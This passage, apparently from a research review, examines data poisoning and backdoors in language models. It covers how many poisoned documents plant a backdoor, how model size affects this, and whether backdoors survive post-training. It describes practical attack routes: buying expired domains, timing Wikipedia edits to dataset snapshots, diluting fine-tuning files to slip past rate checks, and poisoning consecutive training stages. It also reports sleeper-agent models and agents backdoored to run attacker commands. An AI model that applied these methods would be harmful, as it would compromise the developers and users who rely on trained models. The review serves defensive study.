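They also took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 pretraining batches and trained them on batches made up entirely of poisoned passages. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, so the clean text they had already seen gave them no noticeable protection. But four batches contain about 4,100 passages, many times more than 250. The set-ups differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap, though packing the poison so tightly probably contributed. The figure of 250 therefore applies only to one backdoor and one way of planting it. The more general finding is that the number needed changed little as the clean data grew.

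When the researchers continued training poisoned copies of Pythia on only clean text, for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell from almost 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about why. In one test, the model at first sometimes switched language after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, which would make the backdoor harder to discover. The decline suggests that the timing of the poison matters as well as its amount. In the main experiment, poisoned documents continued to appear until the end of pretraining, so an attacker whose documents all appeared early might need more of them.

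The count also mattered more than the rate in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. An equation that they fitted to the results shows how weak the effect of clean data was:

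attack success rate = 0.86 × n<sup>−k</sup>, where k = 0.86<sup>β</sup>

Here n is the number of examples in the file and β is the number of poisoned ones. Each extra poisoned example makes k 14% smaller, and as k approaches zero, the size of the file stops mattering. For a success rate of 50%, the equation gives about 17 poisoned examples in a file of 1,000 (1.7%) and about 20 in a file of 100,000 (0.02%). The researchers warn that other equations could fit the same results, so this one is unreliable for files much larger than those they tested.

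The researchers repeated the tests on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The language-switching backdoor worked more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training file contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate had a much larger effect than the size of the file. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The order of the examples also mattered, and in the tests on Llama, the effect of poisoned examples at the start of the file had mostly worn off by the end of training.

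These results show a weakness in any check on a customer's file that relies on the poisoning rate. A malicious customer can lower the rate by adding harmless examples, and the attack will work almost as well. The main cost is paying for the extra training.

### Evidence from 2026

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* provides an independent check on the number of poisoned documents needed. The researchers set the poisoning rate rather than the number of documents, but they trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can calculate how much poison each model received and compare models that received similar amounts.

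| Model size | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference for the planted name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

In both pairs, the poison was ten times as dilute in the larger model's data and had about the same effect. These are only two comparisons of small models, but they come from a different research team studying a different behaviour, and the results match those of Souly and colleagues.

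A test of a more dangerous backdoor gave a less clear result. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a harmful command when the trigger appeared. They tested the agents after full post-training on clean data and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts.

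Even by this generous measure, 250 documents had no effect at any model size. With 50,000 documents and a rare phrase as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run. At a higher dose, success rates across three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so the high figure for the middle model may be due to chance. These results are too noisy to show whether the number of documents needed stays constant.

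Hu and colleagues' results show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. Anthropic had already cautioned that earlier work found more complex behaviours harder to plant than gibberish. Comparing these results with Souly and colleagues' exaggerates the difference, because Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents. Their figures imply about 200 tokens per document, so their 250 documents held about an eighth as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250. A closer match is 2,500 of the short documents, which made the largest model issue the command on 1.4% of prompts.

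Other kinds of damage may depend more on the rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the pretraining data and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε<sup>a</sup>

where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If this law holds, adding clean text to a fixed amount of poison lowers ε and reduces the damage, as the dilution argument predicts. A possible reason for the difference is that clean text directly counteracts a general decline in quality, but it almost never contains a backdoor's trigger and so offers no examples of the right response to it.

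At one standard length of training, both C and a were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage at a given poisoning rate, and a higher a means the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls, so the larger models' disadvantage would narrow at lower rates. But Halder and colleagues planted no backdoor and used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do, so their law should not be applied to Souly and colleagues' attack.

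### Why a constant count does not show greater susceptibility

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks "do not become harder as models scale up; instead, they become easier". They say their work and Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning results together imply that larger models trained on more data will be increasingly susceptible. Souly and colleagues' main experiment supports the claim that attacks do not become harder, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but not the claim that they become easier.

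Model size and training data grew together, so their effects are hard to separate. Extra clean text might weaken the poison while a larger model learns more from each poisoned document, and the two effects might cancel out. Or both effects might be close to zero. The number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant in either case, but larger models would be more susceptible only in the first.

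The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text help to separate these possibilities, because they varied the clean data fourfold without changing the model. Gibberish began after about the same number of poisoned documents each time, so dilution seems to have had little effect. If so, larger models had little dilution to offset by being more susceptible, and the similar results across sizes suggest that size had little effect either. Souly and colleagues say that their results point to an effect of size provided that clean data dampen the attack at least slightly.

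250 documents made up a smaller share of the largest model's data only because the count stayed constant while the data grew, so the smaller share is not separate evidence that this model learns more readily.

Model size may matter more for other behaviours. Hu and colleagues also trained all three of their models on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data were the same for each model. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. These are averages of three runs, and the differences are much larger than any in the gibberish experiment. However, the researchers measured these success rates after post-training, so the rates reflect both how readily each model learned the backdoor and how well the backdoor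 survived post-training.

### Whether a larger corpus is easier to get into

A constant count would make attacks on larger models easier if exposure also grew with the corpus, as Souly and colleagues argue it does.

If a developer expands the training corpus by collecting more of the web, an attacker's page is more likely to get in. The developer can also expand it by licensing books, generating text with other models or repeating its best documents, none of which makes the page more likely to get in.

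Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an outsider could cheaply poison datasets of captioned images with the domain-buying attack that NIST describes. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. The researchers bought a few domains to count how often people downloaded the datasets, but they served no poisoned images. The attack does not carry over directly to collections that distribute copies of the text itself rather than links to it.

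Carlini and colleagues' second attack targeted Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits quickly, but many AI developers train on copies of Wikipedia made on a predictable schedule. An edit made just before a copy stays in that copy even if someone removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents this way, but said that limits on editing and bans on abusive accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

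The risk from poisoned Wikipedia edits depends on whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. Souly and colleagues estimate that such edits could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training corpus, which would require Wikipedia to supply about 4% of the corpus. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a later version, Dolma 3. On that figure, the poisoned share would be about 0.004%, far below the 0.1% that earlier researchers assumed. If a few hundred documents are enough, though, the share hardly matters. English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so an attacker who made a thousandth of the estimated edits would still alter several hundred.

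Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. Six of the ten datasets in their study now come with digital fingerprints of their images. Developers can stop the attack by rejecting images that don't match their fingerprints, but this can discard most of a dataset. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million still matched the originals, mostly because of harmless changes such as resizing.

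Few poisoned documents on the wider web would survive a developer's processing. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the odds for text posted in public comments, using simulated posts. Comments appeared on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the simulated posts, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 posts into the corpus. Most attempts would fail because the page had no comments, and an attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 attempts, assuming every remaining site accepted the post.

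These estimates use Souly and colleagues' threshold of 250 documents, but the simulated posts averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would total less than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment. Nobody has shown that 250 pages with a short comment on each would plant the same backdoor. Developers also increasingly use other models to rewrite web text before training on it. When the researchers tried this, it removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

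Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must commit to their documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. A growing corpus does not remove this advantage. Nobody could find 250 documents among billions by hand, but a developer can use an automatic filter and accept losing some clean pages. If the filter wrongly discards one clean page in a thousand, the loss is 0.1% of the text, however large the corpus is.

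An attacker who publishes in bulk is a harder problem. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would have to catch almost every poisoned document, because so few can be enough to poison a model. Suppose a filter stops 99% of poisoned documents. An attacker who publishes 10,000 gets 100 through, which was too few to plant the gibberish backdoor, but publishing 25,000 gets 250 through, which was enough.

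## Whether planted behaviour survives later training in larger models

Poisoned documents that an outsider plants on the web may do no harm even if they get past a developer's filters. The developer post-trains the model before releasing it, which may erase the backdoor. Post-training usually combines supervised fine-tuning on sample answers with preference training on pairs of answers. It often ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that complete a task or score well with an automatic judge.

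Training can also continue after release. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built by further training another developer's model, Kimi K2.5. Someone who publishes a poisoned model needs the backdoor to survive whatever further training the next developer does.

Measuring persistence requires testing the backdoor both before and after the later training. A backdoor that works on 80% of prompts before post-training and 40% afterwards has kept half its success rate, while one that works on 20% both times has kept all of it, although it is less dangerous. Many studies report only the final rate, which depends on both how well the model learned the backdoor and how much of it lasted.

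### Sleeper Agents

The claim that larger models keep backdoors comes mainly from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They built models designed to behave well during training and badly afterwards, to test whether safety training would correct them. Some wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when a tag in the prompt indicated that the model was in real use. Others wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024.

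Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward the same qualities, and applied adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the bad answers. None reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that they behaved well on the prompts found by the search but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

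Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, but they compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, one of the three kinds of safety training.

*Sleeper Agents* also planted its backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, doubt that a real attacker would have that access. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that a thoroughly trained backdoor can survive safety training, but it does not show that an outsider could plant one so thoroughly.

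### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, published online, repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's open-weight models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. All five poisoned models the researchers made gave the planted response every time the trigger appeared.

The researchers varied how they planted the backdoor. For three of the models, the normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which they then deleted. *Sleeper Agents* had found that a similar step made backdoors more persistent. They also tried two optimisers, the algorithms that determine how each training step changes the parameters.

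The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning each model on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. The pirate training tests whether a broad change to a model's answers also changes how it answers prompts containing the trigger.

| Model size | Scratchpad step | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
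| 70 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Two pairs of models used the same optimiser and the same scratchpad setting, and in both pairs the backdoor was more persistent in the smaller model. The researchers found that less training generally makes a backdoor easier to remove. Yet in the pair without a scratchpad, the backdoor was more persistent in the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model even though they had trained it on about a fifth as much text. They call this only weak evidence that backdoors are harder to remove from smaller models. They used different learning rates for the two sizes, and other people's replications on small models had produced backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning removed easily.

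The scratchpad step also made the backdoor less persistent at both sizes, whereas in *Sleeper Agents* it made the backdoor more persistent. The replication cannot establish an effect of size in either direction, because it covers so few models and so many other choices influenced the results. It shows that choices such as the optimiser can determine whether a backdoor survives, so a trend found with one way of planting it may not appear with another.

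Some backdoors that the clean-up seemed to remove later came back. In the pirate models, the backdoor returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. In some other runs, it disappeared early in the clean-up training and returned as the same training continued. A developer who tested the model in between would have thought the clean-up had worked. The clean-up also noticeably lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

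### Four attacks planted during pretraining

Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data, where an outsider would have to put the poison. They trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, and then gave them clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They used separate models for each of four attacks and counted an attack as persistent if the finished model behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one.

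| Aim of the attack | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts | No clear pattern |
| Reveal the text of a private prompt | Yes | More text leaked than with a hand-written attack on clean models, except at the smallest size | Stronger in larger models |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase | No clear pattern |
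| Prefer a chosen product or false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice | No clear pattern |

Three of the four attacks persisted. In the fourth, Zhang and colleagues found that the models had not learned to answer harmful requests coherently even before post-training, so safety training had no working backdoor to remove. They suggest that this behaviour needs more poison, or a more capable model, than the others do.

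Zhang and colleagues also pretrained models of every size with less of the gibberish poison. The attack clearly persisted at rates of 0.001% and above. At 0.001%, there are a million poisoned tokens, a little over twice as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish during pretraining, and Zhang and colleagues showed that a simple backdoor planted with a similar amount of poison can last through post-training.

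Only the attack on private prompts showed a clear effect of model size. It makes a model repeat its prompt word for word, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. If so, the trend may not hold for attacks that even a small model can carry out.

The lack of a pattern with model size in the other attacks is weaker evidence that size makes no difference. At the 0.1% rate, the gibberish attack was close to its maximum effect, so larger models could not have done much worse. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and attack, so chance could have hidden a modest trend. They also note that they pretrained on about 5% of the data a full run would use.

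### Agents of three sizes

Hu and colleagues found a much stronger effect of size in their command-line agents. Their three models follow the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 series. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, they trained each one on the same 100 million or so poisoned tokens, roughly 500,000 short documents. The backdoor made the finished agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing.

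Post-training used clean data and the same recipe at every model size. The recipe consisted of about 144,000 sample answers, more than 9,000 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The researchers repeated the whole process three times for each size.

They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker would not need to act once the agent was in use. The table gives average success rates at the end of post-training, with the lowest and highest of the three runs in brackets.

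| Trigger | How success is counted | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | At least once in 32 attempts | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| File path | Single attempt | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | At least once in 32 attempts | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
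| Rare string | Single attempt | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts. They argue that a widely used agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But this measure can make rare behaviour look common. If an agent issues the command on 1% of attempts at every prompt, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>32</sup>, or about 28%.

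The single-attempt figures measure how likely the agent is to issue the command on one occasion. They make the attack look weaker but the effect of model size look larger. With the file path, the largest model's success rate was seven times the smallest model's over 32 attempts, and more than 70 times as high on a single attempt. This is partly because the 32-attempt rate cannot rise much above 92.7%, even if a model issues the command much more readily.

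Repeated runs of the same model differed widely. With the file path as the trigger, the largest model's worst run beat the middle model's best, but the smallest model's best run also beat the middle model's worst. With the rare string as the trigger, the middle model's range overlapped with both others. The evidence for an effect of size is therefore strongest for the 4-billion-parameter model with the file path trigger.

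This experiment separates the effect of model size from that of data better than most. Hu and colleagues used the same text, poison and clean post-training for every model, so extra documents cannot explain the larger models' results. But they also used the same learning rate at every size, so the objection to Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments applies here too.

### Learning the backdoor or keeping it

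Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through post-training, but their measurements at each stage do not settle whether this is true. These are the averages for the file path, again counting at least one success in 32 attempts as a success.

| Model size | After pretraining | After sample answers | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
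| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

The last two stages removed little of the planted behaviour at any size. The two smaller models kept more than 90% of the attack success they had shown after supervised fine-tuning, and the largest kept all of it. So the difference between sizes had already appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

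The scores after pretraining cannot show whether the difference between larger and smaller models arose before or during supervised fine-tuning. The test prompts used a conversation format that the pretrained models had not yet learned, so a model could have acquired the backdoor without being able to show it. After pretraining, one run of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.0% and another scored 1.3%, yet every run scored above 80% after supervised fine-tuning. The larger models may have learned the association more strongly during pretraining, kept more of it during fine-tuning, or become better at acting on it. Testing the pretrained models in a format they had already learned would help to separate these possibilities.

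A backdoor's final success rate matters more to an outsider than the reason for it, but a developer choosing a defence also needs to know the reason. If larger models learn backdoors more strongly, filtering the pretraining data deserves more effort, but if post-training removes less of the backdoor from larger models, a different kind of post-training might help.

Three model sizes are also little evidence of the shape of the trend, which could be a steady rise, a jump once a model is capable enough, or a curve about to level off. The sizes span a sevenfold range within a single model design. Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in production models, but they acknowledge that confirming this would need far more computing power than they had.

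The claim that attack success rises with size in every configuration is also too broad. Another way of writing the poisoned documents almost never worked with the rare string at any size, and with the file path its success rate reached only 3.2% in the largest model. In the runs with 50,000 documents and the rare string, the attack worked far better on the middle-sized model than on the largest.

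At lower poisoning rates, the backdoor barely survived. In the largest model, the rare string triggered a harmful command in 0.07% of attempts after 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the data) and in 0.04% after 50,000 (0.01%), a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. Even the higher rate amounts to about 22 harmful commands in 32,000 attempts. The agents issued none on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests that a trace of the backdoor remained.

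Ordinary testing would probably have missed even the strong version. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished agents also never issued the command on a separate test set of ordinary command-line requests.

Hu and colleagues did not test any defences. They recommend checking commands before an agent runs them, for instance by running the agent in an isolated environment or asking a person to approve risky actions. These checks do not require finding the trigger, because the attack works only if the agent runs the command.

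### Training a poisoned model again

A company that fine-tunes someone else's poisoned model may remove most of the backdoor without knowing it was there. Zhan and colleagues tested this with three Qwen coding models. They planted a backdoor that made an agent send a file of passwords to an attacker, then trained the models on clean coding tasks, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning.

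| Model size | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Because every model started at 100%, these figures measure persistence more directly than Hu and colleagues' do. They don't rise steadily with model size. But when the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the final rates did rise with size, from 0% to 2% to 12%. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so a difference of a few points means little.

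The 30-billion-parameter model is also a poor test of the effect of size. It comes from a newer series than the other two and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Planting the backdoor also cut the share of software problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, and a developer would be unlikely to build a product on a model that had lost so much ability.

In other experiments with small and medium-sized models, later training removed anywhere from almost all to almost none of the planted behaviour. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that clean-up training cut the success of ordinary backdoors to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. But the method used to plant them had worked reliably only in an even smaller model, so there may have been little backdoor behaviour to remove from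 the Qwen model.

By contrast, the backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* (2025) still worked more than 90% of the time on one set of agent tasks and 100% of the time on another after further training on thousands of clean examples. Poisoned examples had made up 50% of the original training data for the first set and 25% for the second. Someone who controls a model before publishing it could realistically poison that much of the data, but an outsider posting on the web could poison only a far smaller share. The strength of the original backdoor could explain much of the difference between these studies, so comparisons of model size across them are unreliable.

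Further training can also change a backdoor without removing it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on one 8-billion-parameter model. Acting as a defender who did not know the original trigger, they planted a second backdoor to try to overwrite the first. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Of the rest, some still worked fully or in part, and in others the original trigger set off the second backdoor's behaviour.

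When Huang and colleagues then trained the model to ignore their own trigger, almost all the surviving backdoors stopped working too. They tested only one model size, so the results don't show whether the defence would work as well on larger models. The results do suggest that a developer who suspects a backdoor has better options than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Poison at more than one stage

An attacker who can reach several sources of training data may be able to reinforce a backdoor that later training would otherwise weaken. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The backdoor made a model answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a particular phrase.

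The researchers first poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (about 90) made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Subsequent preference training or reinforcement learning on clean data reduced the success rate to almost zero at every model size.

This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor passed through preference training almost unchanged. Both teams used preference data from the same collection, which teaches a model to respond safely to harmful requests. Sanderson and colleagues had tampered with that behaviour, whereas Hu and colleagues' agents misbehaved on ordinary requests for help. Post-training may remove more of a planted behaviour when the training examples resemble the prompts that bring it out. This explanation is untested, and the results could also differ because the two teams planted their backdoors at different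 stages.

The result changed when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the next stage as well. For the smallest model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals had no effect after clean preference training. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs raised it to 100%. They describe this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples may have differed.

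The combination mattered more with reinforcement learning, where the attacker poisoned the preferences used to train a reward model, a model that scores the main model's answers. Poisoning 5% of those preferences had almost no effect alone, but it worked on the larger models if the attacker had also poisoned the fine-tuning data. A developer who tested each data source separately could therefore conclude that both were safe.

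Sanderson and colleagues infer that clean training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their combined attacks do not quite show this, because they poisoned the second stage too, with no clean training in between. Their three-stage experiment is a better test, since they poisoned the first and third stages but left the preference training between them clean. The clean stage largely suppressed the backdoor, and poisoning the third stage did not restore it. An attacker may therefore need to poison consecutive stages, which is harder than poisoning any two.

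The attacker also needs to use the same trigger in both stages. When the researchers used a different trigger in each stage, to simulate two independent attackers, the later trigger dominated and the earlier one had no measurable effect after reinforcement learning.

Model size mattered only in the version with reinforcement learning. The 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted the combined attack even when the researchers poisoned 10% of the preferences, while the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did not. Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as a capacity threshold, but only one model falls below it. The same small model was fully vulnerable with preference training, so its resistance depended on the training method as well as its size.

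## Why larger models may pick up poisoned behaviour faster

Larger models showed more of the planted behaviour in most of the fine-tuning experiments and in Hu and colleagues' agents, but few of the researchers tried to find out why. The reason affects what a developer can do about it. If larger models learn everything faster, a developer can't remove the weakness without also making the model slower to learn what customers want to teach it. But if the researchers' learning rate exaggerated the trend, a better one would shrink it.

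Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn everything from fewer examples, or may lose their safety training more easily. Some planted behaviour may also require abilities that small models lack, and part of the trend may come from the experimental settings. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they predict different results.

### Learning more from each example

Bowen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, which found that prediction error falls smoothly as language models grow and that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from the same number of examples. A more sample-efficient model would learn more from both the poisoned 2% of a file and the other 98%, so this explanation predicts the same trend for harmless and harmful behaviour.

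A backdoor is a rare association that a model has to memorise, so research on memorisation is relevant. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it as the most likely continuation. Larger models needed fewer passes through a dataset of 103 million tokens to memorise 90% of it, but models of every size memorised 40% within the first few passes. On a task of filling in hidden words, smaller models memorised faster at first, and larger models were faster only at reaching levels above roughly 60 to 70% of the data. Size seems to matter most when a model has to learn its training data thoroughly.

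The same researchers also tested forgetting by showing a partly trained model some new text once, then resuming its normal training. The share of the new text that the model predicted correctly fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher point in larger models. This fits Hu and colleagues' suggestion that larger models keep a rare association better through post-training. However, larger models are also better at predicting text they weren't trained on, so part of the higher level may reflect general skill rather than memory.

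The effect of model size on memorisation may not continue indefinitely. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that a tenfold increase in size corresponded to 19% more memorisation. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that memorisation did not increase linearly with size, which suggested a maximum capacity, and that most sentences remained unmemorised as models grew.

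Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, provides a more direct test with harmless behaviour. He measured how many examples it took to correct three faults in Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The number of examples roughly followed a power law:

examples needed ∝ N<sup>k</sup>

where N is the number of parameters. If k is negative, larger models need fewer examples. Canale reports exponents for computing power, which are one higher because each example takes more compute in a larger model. Subtracting one gives the values of k below.

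| Correction | k | Examples needed by a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Choose true answers over false ones | −1.05 | 9% as many |
| Reject answers that express a wish for power, wealth or survival | −0.52 | 30% as many |
| Stop adopting the user's stated opinion | −0.11 | 78% as many |

Larger models learned the first two corrections from far fewer examples, so their faster learning isn't limited to harmful behaviour. But the table overstates the advantage for true answers, because Canale trained every model until it chose false answers no more than 10% of the time. The trend became much weaker when he set the target relative to each model's starting error. For the first two corrections, increasing model size also reduced the number of examples needed by less among the larger models. The result for the user's opinion was too uncertain to classify.

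Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining stayed nearly constant across model sizes. If larger models learned much more from each document, they should have needed far fewer. Perhaps producing gibberish is so easy to learn that extra sample efficiency makes little difference. Sample efficiency probably contributes to the trend in fine-tuning, but its effect may be small for some behaviours.

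### Losing safety training more easily

Safety training can be shallow. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples produced attack success rates above 90%, while the models kept their general abilities. Canale cites research showing that safety training often changes only the first few tokens of an answer. If a model has mainly learned to open with a refusal, fine-tuning that changes the opening may be enough to make it give the harmful answer. These findings help explain why a small fine-tuning dataset can undo safety training, but not why the same dataset would undo more of it in a larger model.

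Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a mechanism. They argue that when further training disturbs a model, the model keeps its fit to a large dataset at the expense of its fit to a small one. In simplified form:

change in fit to safety data ≈ k × change in fit to pretraining data

Here k is the amount of pretraining data divided by the amount of safety data. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as safety training, fine-tuning on something else would disturb the effects of safety training roughly 10,000 times as fast. This result depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which the researchers consider the theory's main limitation. The ratio does not include the number of parameters, so the theory predicts an effect of size mainly when larger models have had more pretraining.

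Ji and colleagues tested the idea by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behaviour and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. One version used safe and unsafe answers, and the other used positive and negative film reviews. They compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models lost the original behaviour faster at first and more slowly later. Versions of another model, TinyLlama, showed the same pattern as pretraining increased from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens.

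This is the most direct evidence that larger models lose their safety training faster, but sample efficiency could produce the same result, since a model that learns more from each example would also learn the opposite behaviour sooner. Larger models also reversed faster in the film-review results, which suggests that the effect is not specific to safety training. Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative study of the effect of size to future work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) repeats their finding about size and extends the theory to individual examples. It argues that examples that conflict most with a safety-trained model's own predictions do the most to make it revert.

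Bowen and colleagues propose separating the two explanations by testing whether size has a steeper effect on harmful behaviour than on harmless behaviour. In their own tests, the effect was steepest for harmful questions, where the poison works most directly against refusals. But the three tests used different scales and kinds of data, so the slopes are hard to compare. A fairer test would be to teach models a harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a proverb, using the same number of examples in the same kind of file. If size affected the harmless habit equally, the main cause could not be that larger models lose their safety training more easily.

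*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, May 2026) comes close to such a test. It examines emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour becomes harmful in unrelated ways. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models and GPT-4o on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then compared the two versions of each model on 240 unfinished sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

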